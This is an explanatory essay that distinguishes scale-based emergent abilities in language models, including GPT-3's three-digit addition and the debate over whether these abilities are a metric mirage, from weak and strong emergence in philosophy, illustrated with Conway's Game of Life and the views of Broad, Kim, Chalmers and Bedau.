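# Emergent capabilities in machine learning and emergence in philosophy: two ideas often confused

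## What is being compared when an AI capability is called emergent?

Emergence has two established meanings that bear on artificial intelligence. In machine learning, a capability is emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, especially when it appears suddenly. In philosophy and the study of complex systems, emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. An ant colony, for example, behaves in ways that no single ant does, and the question is how the colony's behavior depends on the ants. Writers often move from one meaning to the other without noticing, and treat a sudden rise in test scores as evidence that nobody can explain the system from its components, a claim that needs different evidence.

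### Networks, training and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that nothing a single unit does is mysterious. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of parameters.

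Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. For each example, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, or loss. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the desired output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Programmers choose the algorithm and the data, but they do not write in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. For this reason, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed".

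Scale covers three quantities: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the amount of computation, or compute, which is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. Loss tends to fall with scale along a regular curve, known as a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

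where C is the compute (or the model size, or the amount of data), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. The exponent α is usually small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. Such a curve is an empirical regularity, and it holds only while the architecture, the data and the training recipe stay comparable. Within those limits a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a much larger one. Against that background, a capability that seems to come from nowhere stands out.

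Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, rather than by loss. The score also depends on whether they test a trained network alone or an agent system, which is a network together with the software, memory, tools and environment through which it acts over many steps. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) stressed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the model is only one component of an AI system. For example, an agent system can add perfectly even if its network adds badly, because it passes every sum to a calculator.

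### Three-digit addition, compared four ways

The most familiar example of an emergent capability comes from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested each model on 2,000 random problems adding two whole numbers below 1,000. Each prompt began with 50 solved examples, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. The model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.9%, the one with 13 billion scored 8.4%, and the one with 175 billion scored about 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) used this result as one of three examples of abrupt change with scale, and later papers have repeated it.

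The numbers are now out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the old result is still a good example, because someone who says that addition "emerged" in GPT-3 could be making any of four comparisons.

| What is compared | The question about addition | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model with a smaller one | Does the 175-billion-parameter model add where the 6.7-billion-parameter model fails? | Test scores from models of several sizes |
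| A later point in training with an earlier one | When during its training did the largest model begin to add correctly? | Test scores from saved copies of one model |
| What a model can do with what its developers trained it to do | Did anyone train GPT-3 to add, and how many sums were in its training text? | The training objective and the training data |
| A whole network with its parts | How do units that cannot add three-digit numbers produce the sum together? | The network's internal workings |

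Most of the machine-learning literature uses a definition that compares larger models with smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Its graphs plot benchmark performance against training compute. Typically, performance stays close to random guessing until compute reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance.

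The definition, read literally, is broader than that picture. CSET observes that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly intend both. An ability that improved slightly with every doubling of compute would satisfy it. Whether the jumps are as sudden as they look is a separate dispute, and the answer depends largely on how strictly the benchmark grades answers. The GPT-3 family also has no member between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the addition curve is just a straight line joining those two sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, think that intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth transition in cases like this.

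Whether an ability is "not present" at a given size also depends on the model family and its training. On a benchmark that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, the accuracy of GPT-3 models began to rise at 13 billion parameters, while that of Google's LaMDA models began to rise only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability and that better training data may lower it. Their list of emergent abilities includes eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, in models that had received extra training in writing out the intermediate steps. The 0.9% score therefore applies to one family of models under one test procedure and doesn't establish a minimum size for a network that can add.

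Another comparison is between earlier and later points in training, with the size of the network held fixed. Abrupt changes occur here too. Ganguli and colleagues mention "grokking", the name for sudden gains that researchers have seen while training a single model on algorithmic tasks. The GPT-3 addition scores come from finished models, so we can't tell from them whether the largest model reached its 80% within a short stretch of training or improved gradually throughout.

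**What the model can do and what it was trained to do.** Bommasani and colleagues define emergence as behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to perform a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, which they call "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Performance on the addition test depends heavily on in-context learning. With the same weights, the largest model scored about 34% with no solved examples in the prompt, about 66% with one, and 80% with fifty.

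Nobody set GPT-3 addition as a training task, but a model that must predict the next token in a text full of sums will lower its loss by getting them right. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 test problems and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1. This is decent evidence that the model had not memorized a table of answers. It may still have seen many other sums, because the search looked only for the test problems, written in two ways.

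Rogers and Luccioni argue that "not trained for it" can mean two things. It can mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the property. They see no evidence for any such emergent property, since nobody has a method for tracing a model's output back to all the relevant text. It can also mean that the developers did not know what was in the data. They say that training a language model is, in that case, a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web.

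One comparison is between a whole network and its parts at a single time, without reference to other models or earlier stages of training. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to computer science, calls a property of a whole system emergent if the individual parts do not have it, such as the shininess of a grain of gold, which a single gold atom lacks. GPT-3's ability to add is clearly emergent in this sense, but so is nearly everything else a network does, including what the smaller GPT-3 models could do. CSET describes this kind of emergence as the rule in deep learning, and Rogers and Luccioni would extend it to a small network that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

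If the label applies so widely, the interesting question is how the parts produce the result. Two studies investigate this without relying on a jump in performance between model sizes. *Modular Arithmetic* found separate pathways for different digit positions, even in models that read a number such as 147 as a single token. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studied three-digit addition, a task GPT-3 became known for. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give. A simple linear probe did poorly at every layer, while the accuracy of other probes rose across the layers.

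Unlike the 2022 definition, Zichao Wei's *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) uses "emergence" without comparing smaller and larger models. Wei trained a grid-shaped network with 18,658 parameters to judge whether a string of symbols was a legal arithmetic expression. Each cell of the grid responds only to its neighborhood, and the only feedback was one yes-or-no signal for each string. The grid settled into an ordered pattern that correlated, at about 0.71, with the chart that a standard parsing algorithm would fill in. Wei calls this emergence because global order grew out of local interaction, even though the network was doing the task it had been trained to do. The same standard would exclude GPT-3, because its attention mechanism lets distant positions in a text influence one another directly.

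### Competing definitions

Rogers and Luccioni found four definitions of emergence in research on language models. Two concern scale: the 2022 definition, and a stricter version that requires the change to be sharp and unforeseeable. The other two concern training, and they contradict each other. Some researchers call a property emergent when the model shows it without explicit training, and others when the model learned it from its training data, though "learned" would describe that equally well.

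*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reaches further back, starting with George Henry Lewes, who wrote in 1877 of successive stages of evolution, and then the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay on levels of complexity. John Hopfield's 1982 work compares parts with a whole, since it treats memory as a collective property of many simple neurons. The survey then covers the 2022 definition and a looser use of "emergent" for whatever a model picks up in training and displays through in-context learning. Its last entry is *Large Language Models and Emergence* by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), which would require a new and simpler description of the network's internal organization that still predicts its behavior.

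Berti and colleagues conclude that these definitions differ more about where to look for emergence than about what it is. That seems to understate the disagreement, because a benchmark curve and a network's internal organization are different things, and a person can know everything about the curve without knowing how the network is organized.

### Unpredictable from what, and to whom?

In most accounts of emergence, the new capability is also unpredictable. Krakauer and colleagues rightly ask what this means, because the meaning of "unpredictable" depends on what is being compared.

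When Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent, they mean mainly that nobody could have forecast it by extending the scores of smaller models. Someone who had only the addition scores up to 6.7 billion parameters, all below 1%, would have had little reason to expect 80% at 175 billion. This is a limit on one method of forecasting, and the overall loss of such models is still predictable. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all tasks changes slowly, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to forecast than the average for the season.

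Whether a capability can be predicted from the network's parts is a separate question. Havlík notes that a trained network with fixed weights is in principle deterministic. A chatbot's replies vary mostly because developers deliberately add a random choice. Anyone who has the weights can therefore work out what the network will answer to 652 + 185 by doing the multiplications and additions. But Havlík holds that it is practically impossible to infer from the behavior of single neurons which abilities a network will acquire, and when. CSET adds that "very difficult" does not mean "impossible", the term that applies to what philosophers call strong emergence.

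A capability may also be called emergent because it surprised people, and surprise depends on the observer. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a skill can go unnoticed in a finished model until someone happens to enter a prompt that calls for it. Observers can also get better at predicting what models will do. CSET describes the forecasting competitions of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which researchers' 2021 forecasts fell far short of what language models achieved on certain tasks by 2022. The next year's forecasts were much closer.

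OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. On some other benchmarks, even a model trained with half the compute of the next was a poor guide to how the next would perform. Rogers and Luccioni object to comparing these cases, because OpenAI knew in advance which evaluation it wanted to predict and had worked to make its scaling predictable, while nobody had prepared the other benchmarks for forecasting. Some of the difference in predictability may therefore come from the forecasters' preparation rather than from the abilities themselves.

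## What do philosophers mean by weak and strong emergence?

In part-whole emergence, a whole depends on its parts but is also new in some way relative to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses the example of a tornado. It depends at every moment on the air, dust and debris that compose it, yet a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Almost everyone in the debate accepts the dependence. They disagree about the newness, and in particular about whether someone who knew everything about the parts could work out everything about the whole.

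A weakly emergent property of a system follows from the system's parts and their interactions, but only by a long derivation or in a way that surprises people. Someone with complete knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern them could deduce it. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent property from that knowledge, even in principle.

### Broad's archangel

Strong emergence is the older idea. George Henry Lewes, who brought the word "emergent" into philosophy in 1875, contrasted emergent effects with resultant ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can calculate a resultant effect by adding or subtracting its separate causes. The weight of a bag of apples, for example, is a resultant. C. D. Broad made the idea of emergence much more precise in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925).

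For Broad, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other arrangements. The parts and their arrangement still fix the property completely, since every whole with the same parts in the same arrangement has it and nothing else does. A trans-ordinal law, which connects one level of organization with the next, links the parts to the property. Scientists can discover such a law by observation, but they cannot derive it from the laws of the lower level.

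Broad meant that the deduction is impossible in principle, not merely hard. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who could also perceive the microscopic world. According to Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, the archangel could work out the microscopic structure of ammonia but not its smell.

The early emergentists put various chemical and biological properties in the same class, and they were mostly wrong. Quantum chemistry and molecular biology later explained much that had looked underivable. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, calls the mistake understandable given the science of the time, but it shows how easily people can mistake a gap in current knowledge for a property that cannot be derived. Broad wanted the search for mechanisms to continue, and he thought even a failed search teaches people details they would not otherwise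 have looked for. But he worried that enthusiasts would ignore laws that really are new at a higher level.

According to Kim, deducing a higher-level property takes three steps. Scientists define the property by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. They then find the lower-level thing that fills this role and explain how it does so. A gene, for example, is defined as whatever transmits inherited traits from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to fill this role, and molecular biology explains how. On Kim's account, a property is emergent when it cannot be defined by its causal role, so the other two steps cannot be carried out.

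An emergent property in this sense can still be predictable from experience. If a certain brain state has always come with pain, a doctor can expect pain the next time. But the doctor cannot tell from the brain state alone why it should come with pain rather than an itch. Kim adds that a property is not emergent if it can be derived mathematically, however long the calculation.

Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in the low-level domain. The published version, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), as quoted by Closer to Truth, adds that the phenomenon must arise from that domain. Chalmers allows the deduction to use every low-level fact, including the position of each particle in the whole itself at every moment, whereas Broad's archangel has to start from the parts in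 isolation or in other wholes. Fewer properties will therefore count as strongly emergent under Chalmers's definition.

### A glider, step by step

Weak emergence is easiest to see in a world with very few rules. The mathematician John Conway devised one, the Game of Life, and both Chalmers and Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, use it as an illustration. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbors, counting the diagonal ones. At each step all the cells change at once, by two rules:

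- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive. Otherwise it dies.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In the diagram, # marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one.

```
step 0      step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4

. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
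. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

Between step 0 and step 1, the live cell in row 1, counting from the top, and the leftmost cell in row 3 die because each has only one live neighbor. Two dead cells, one in row 2 and one in row 4, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbors. The dead cell in the middle of the pattern has five, too many to come alive. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbors and survive. Each later step works the same way, with two deaths and two births.

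| Change | Cells that die (number of live neighbors) | Cells that come alive (three live neighbors each) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to 1 | Row 1, column 2 (one); row 3, column 1 (one) | Row 2, column 1; row 4, column 2 |
| Step 1 to 2 | Row 2, column 1 (one); row 3, column 2 (four) | Row 3, column 1; row 4, column 3 |
| Step 2 to 3 | Row 2, column 3 (one); row 3, column 1 (one) | Row 2, column 2; row 3, column 4 |
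| Step 3 to 4 | Row 2, column 2 (one); row 3, column 3 (four) | Row 2, column 3; row 4, column 4 |

At step 4 the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. No cell has moved, because cells only switch on and off. The rules contain nothing about gliders, motion or direction. The calculation used only those rules and the starting pattern, so the glider's travel follows entirely from them.

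### Shortcuts, and patterns that may have none

Those four steps are enough to predict the glider for as long as the space around it stays empty. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so the next four steps must repeat the last four from the new position. Dividing t by 4 therefore gives the glider's position and shape after t steps. The quotient is the number of cells it has shifted both down and to the right, and the remainder determines which of the four shapes it has. After 1,000,003 steps, for example, the glider has the shape shown at step 3, shifted by 250,000 cells in each direction. The division gives this result almost immediately, without the million steps a computer would need if it applied the rules.

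The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, in a slightly different arrangement, but nobody knows a formula like that for it. It spreads irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. If it kept throwing off gliders, it would grow forever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it does is to run it. Bedau reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

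The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is much faster than running the process itself. The work of predicting step t grows roughly in proportion to t for an irreducible process, but only with the number of digits in t for the glider. Strictly, the claim has to cover many steps or many starting patterns, because once somebody has run a particular pattern, everyone else can look up the answer.

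Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for predicting what the R pentomino will do. Bedau concedes this and relies on experience with such patterns. There is, however, a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Groups of patterns that emit and destroy gliders can work as logic gates, and Conway proved that these gates can form a universal computer, one able to run any algorithm. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, so the same limit applies to Life. This result concerns all patterns over unlimited time, and anyone can still find out whether a given cell will be alive at step 5,000 by running 5,000 steps.

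A process can follow simple regularities even if its details can only be learned by running it. Random starting grids, for example, usually produce a glider quickly. Bedau points out that an observer can run many grids, measure how often this happens, and state the frequency as a law of probability, even though for most grids the only way to know whether a glider will appear is to run them.

### Two definitions of weak emergence

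Bedau defines weak emergence for a system that has parts, rules by which the states of the parts change, and external conditions. In a closed and deterministic system such as Life, the external conditions are just the starting pattern. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules and conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rules over and over. Bedau calls this a "purely formal notion". Whether a shorter derivation exists does not depend on whether anyone has looked for one. A being with vastly greater powers of calculation would still have to run the simulation, though it would run it faster than people can.

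Chalmers's definition of weak emergence depends on an observer. As a first approximation, he calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low-level domain. An older note attached to the paper makes the role of the observer more explicit. It describes emergence as "a psychological property" that depends partly on how interesting an observer finds the high-level property and how hard it is for that observer to deduce.

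The Game of Life has cases on which the definitions disagree.

| Case | Bedau: derivable only by simulation? | Chalmers: unexpected given the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A lone glider's path through empty space | No, since dividing by 4 gives its position | Yes, for someone who has seen only the rules |
| The R pentomino settling down after 1,103 steps | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, for nearly everyone |
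| Whether one arbitrary cell is alive at step 900 of the R pentomino | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably not, since nobody expected either answer |

Chalmers calls gliders a clear example of weak emergence, while Bedau holds that anyone can derive a single glider's path without a simulation. Bedau accepts that countless dull facts about Life patterns are weakly emergent, but replies that weak emergence is the norm in complex systems and doesn't make a fact especially interesting. Kim would call none of these cases emergent, because all of them can be calculated from the rules.

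Some philosophers doubt that Bedau's definition is independent of observers. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, made by Jessica Wilson among others, that because the definition is based on what can be derived, it can only be about knowledge and not about the world. The paper responds with a metaphysical reading of Bedau's account. Even without that reading, the objection seems limited, because whether a short derivation exists is a mathematical question, like whether a large number is prime. Unlike surprise, the answer does not change when somebody becomes better at arithmetic.

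Bedau's and Chalmers's definitions of weak emergence don't include suddenness or size, and neither do the definitions of strong emergence. A glider moves at a steady pace, the R pentomino starts with only five live cells, and neither example requires comparing a large grid with a small one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does describe a special case of weak emergence, due to Rueger and McGivern, in which a small change to one controlling quantity sharply alters a system's behavior. Even then, the sharp change must be in the behavior of a single system.

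A weakly emergent pattern can also have an explanation that people understand. Bedau's other example is a model by Norman Packard in which simple agents compete for food, reproduce and pass on their genes with random mutations. Bedau and a colleague added a gene that set each agent's mutation rate. Over many generations, the rates fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Bedau knows of no way to derive this result from the rules without running the model, but he hypothesizes that too much mutation destroys what the population has learned, while too little prevents it from finding anything better. To test this, partway through a run the researchers scrambled the genes that controlled every agent's behavior, so the population had to start learning again. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell back once the agents had recovered the ability to find food.

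Writers sometimes call cases like these strong emergence. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports that simple large-scale models fitted to simulation data predict the Game of Life's emergent properties, while a model built up from the small scale fails. The paper takes this as a sign of strong emergence. But the model that fails is only an approximation, and running Conway's rules still gives the right answer, so nothing in the Game of Life is strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition.

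### Can a strongly emergent property do anything?

Most defenders of strong emergence hold that a strongly emergent property is one that nobody can deduce and that has causal powers of its own, including power over the parts it arises from, which philosophers call downward causation. Kim accepts ordinary cases of downward causation. For example, a vase that weighs a kilogram scatters air molecules as it falls, though no single part of the vase weighs a kilogram. He sees a problem when the higher-level property is supposed to be irreducible.

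Suppose that a pain emerges from a certain brain state, and that the pain causes the nerve activity that pulls a hand away from a stove. Because the pain emerges from the brain state, the laws of nature guarantee that the pain occurs whenever the brain state does. The pain is enough to produce the nerve activity, so the brain state is too, and the pain seems to have no causal role of its own. Kim also rules out a chain in which the brain state causes the pain and the pain then causes the nerve activity, because the relation between the brain state and the pain is not causal.

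This is the causal exclusion argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia states it with an explicit premise, called causal closure, that every physical effect has a purely physical cause. Identifying the pain with the brain state would let the pain have effects, but it would then be reducible and no longer emergent in Kim's sense. If the two are distinct, there are three possibilities. The pain may cause nothing, which is called epiphenomenalism. The hand's movement may have two sufficient causes every time, as when two separately thrown rocks hit a target at the same moment. Or the physical causes may not be sufficient, in which case closure is false. Few people find the double causes plausible, so a strongly emergent property apparently either causes nothing or violates causal closure.

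The usual reply is to accept that closure is false. In a variant of the Game of Life, for example, cells could follow Conway's rules everywhere except beside one particular arrangement of a thousand live cells, where a dead cell with only two live neighbors comes alive anyway. An observer who knew only Conway's rules and the starting grid would predict everything correctly until that arrangement appeared, and would then make mistakes. Such a world is consistent, but it has an extra law that applies only to certain large configurations. Chalmers also considers downward causation coherent, and he describes it as involving laws of this kind.

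A critic may say that the extra power belongs to the individual cells, which were always disposed to come alive in that situation. Some strong emergentists accept this and say the cells have latent powers that appear only in the right arrangement. Others answer that a single law about the large configuration explains more than a list of exceptions for individual cells. Chalmers answers that the simple low-level rules are incomplete either way, and that this is the interesting fact.

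Defenders add that physics has accepted new fundamental forces before, such as electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, and that its basic equations allow for more. That is a fair answer to the charge that strong emergence is unscientific in principle, but it doesn't show that such forces exist in brains or cells. If they did, careful measurement should find matter departing from the known laws, and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, sees "not a scintilla of evidence" of this. Bedau calls irreducible downward causation "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders kept citing the same two authors, in papers that were then about 25 years old.

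Weak emergence has an easier answer to the exclusion argument. A glider is just its cells in a particular arrangement, so when it runs into a pattern that destroys it, the glider and its cells are not rival causes of the collision. Kim himself proposes treating higher and lower levels as levels of description. The same cause can then be described in terms of gliders or cells, and people can give causal explanations in either.

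### Why consciousness is the usual candidate

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A system is conscious, in this sense, if there is something it feels like to be that system. Two thought experiments support the claim. A color-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences.

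A glider is different. Specifying which cells are alive at each step also settles whether a glider is crossing the grid, and nobody can coherently imagine the same cells without it. Chalmers expects the same to be true of chemistry, biology and economics. He thinks a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce the facts of these fields from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. Kim also identifies consciousness as the candidate for strong emergence, but he argues from causal roles. Researchers can define perception or inference by what it does, and engineers have arguably built machines that fit such definitions. The felt quality of pain seems to be more than the job of responding to injury, so it cannot be defined in the way the reduction requires.

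Chalmers holds that consciousness still depends on the brain in a lawful way, and that a duplicate of a person's brain would have the same experiences. But like Broad's trans-ordinal laws, the laws that connect brain states with experiences would be as fundamental as those of physics, and no one could derive them from physics.

Many philosophers reject the argument. One response, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that some apparent features of consciousness are illusions that a complete account of the brain could explain. The history of chemistry is another reason for caution, since Broad's contemporaries were also confident about what nobody would ever deduce. Chalmers's argument does not rest on ignorance in quite the same way, because the color-blind scientist is supposed to know all of physics. But it does rest on people's judgments about what such a scientist could work out,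 and those are hard to check. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is the only case of strong emergence. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) argues for a strongly emergent form of free will.

Even if Chalmers is right, a conscious creature's behavior may still have a complete physical explanation. He distinguishes emergent qualities, which are new features of the world such as the feeling of pain, from emergent behavior, in which matter moves in ways that the low-level laws do not predict. He knows of no established case of emergent behavior, though some interpretations of quantum measurement might supply one. The world could contain emergent qualities without emergent behavior. Someone with complete physical knowledge could then explain every movement of a patient with a toothache, including the mouth movements involved in saying that it hurts, but could not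 deduce what the toothache feels like.

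## Are sudden capability jumps real, or produced by the way answers are scored?

Suddenness is much of what made emergence interesting in machine learning, though not in philosophy. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is typical of the evidence. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that in many such cases models improve smoothly as they grow, and the jump comes from the rule that converts their answers into a score.

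They question the claims that the jumps are sharp and that nobody could have predicted them. Some later evidence supports one claim better than the other.

### How all-or-nothing grading makes a jump

The argument starts from the scaling law for loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly too. Leaving out the floor in the scaling law, this gives

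loss per token = (c/N)^α

p = exp(−(c/N)^α)

where c and α are positive constants. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

share of answers wholly right ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. For five-token answers, the two measures compare as follows.

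| Chance that each token is right | Answers wholly right | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the top two rows, p rises by a third. The exact-match score more than quadruples while the number of wrong tokens only halves, even though both are computed from the same answers.

The formula also explains the long flat stretch before a jump. Exact match equals exp(−L × loss), where L is the answer's length in tokens, so each time the loss halves, the score rises to its square root. If a model family starts with a loss of 1.6 per token, four halvings raise its score on five-token answers from 0.03% to 1.8%, 13.5%, 37% and 61%. On a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, the first two points look like complete failure. The expected number of wrong tokens meanwhile falls from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5,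 with no flat stretch.

GPT-3's addition scores fit this pattern fairly well. If every answer had three digits and the models got each digit right independently, the scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 21%, 44% and 93%. Model size roughly doubles between the first two scores and grows about thirteenfold between the last two, so per-digit accuracy would have risen less per doubling in the steep part of the curve than before it. This calculation is rough because about half the answers have four digits, but it shows how much of the jump could come from the grading rule.

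Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. A model's earlier mistakes affect its later tokens, so errors tend to cluster in the same answers. With five tokens and p = 0.9, the share of fully correct answers could range from 50%, if no answer contains two mistakes, to 90%, if the mistakes all fall in the same answers. Independence gives 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens is 0.5 in every case, because that formula holds without the assumption. If errors clustered completely, exact match would equal p, so a jump in the score would require a jump in p.

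Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way, even though the answer is a single letter. A model usually earns a point if it gives the correct option its highest probability. If it gives the correct option 0.32 and another option 0.34, it scores zero, but swapping those numbers would earn it the point. If the correct option moves into first place on many questions at about the same model size, the average score rises abruptly. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, would barely change.

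Schaeffer and colleagues identify two other factors that make a curve look sharper than it is. The first is that a short test cannot detect a very low success rate. With 100 questions, for example, a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero. The second is that most model families have only a few large members.

### Rescoring the old results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They began with four models from the GPT-3 family, which outsiders could query, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, performance jumped with model size when the researchers graded by exact match, but improved steadily when they graded the same outputs by token edit distance.

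"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" generated more test problems to measure low accuracies. Every model did better than chance, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p and the whole answer right with probability p^L. The original GPT-3 result already pointed this way. Its score of 0.9% on 2,000 problems means 18 right answers, while answering 999 to every problem would get about two right on average.

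Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by this part, noting that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and that the match between the mathematical model and the data was judged only by eye, with no error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, the answer is one digit away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. That is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure mathematical skill, but Schaeffer and colleagues need it only to show that the outputs improved before the exact-match score did.

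Their complaint about the graph is stronger. The plot of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. The extra test data show that the small models did not fail completely, but they don't reduce the largest model's gain.

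The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps reflected abrupt changes in the models, they should appear under any sensible metric. They scored how abruptly performance rose and found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labeled by hand, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. Schaeffer's team also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score.

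The count of 5 in 39 depends on a cutoff. The score is roughly the range of a model family's results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next, and Berti and colleagues say that it had to exceed 100 for a case to count. A family of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The 92% figure would also be more informative alongside a count of how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because widely used metrics will account for more cases of any kind.

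For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of small networks learned to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" to rebuild images appeared. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump from smooth improvement, but each language-model result has to be examined separately to determine whether that happened.

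Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They said that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while others are artifacts of the metric.

### Does it matter, if people want the whole answer?

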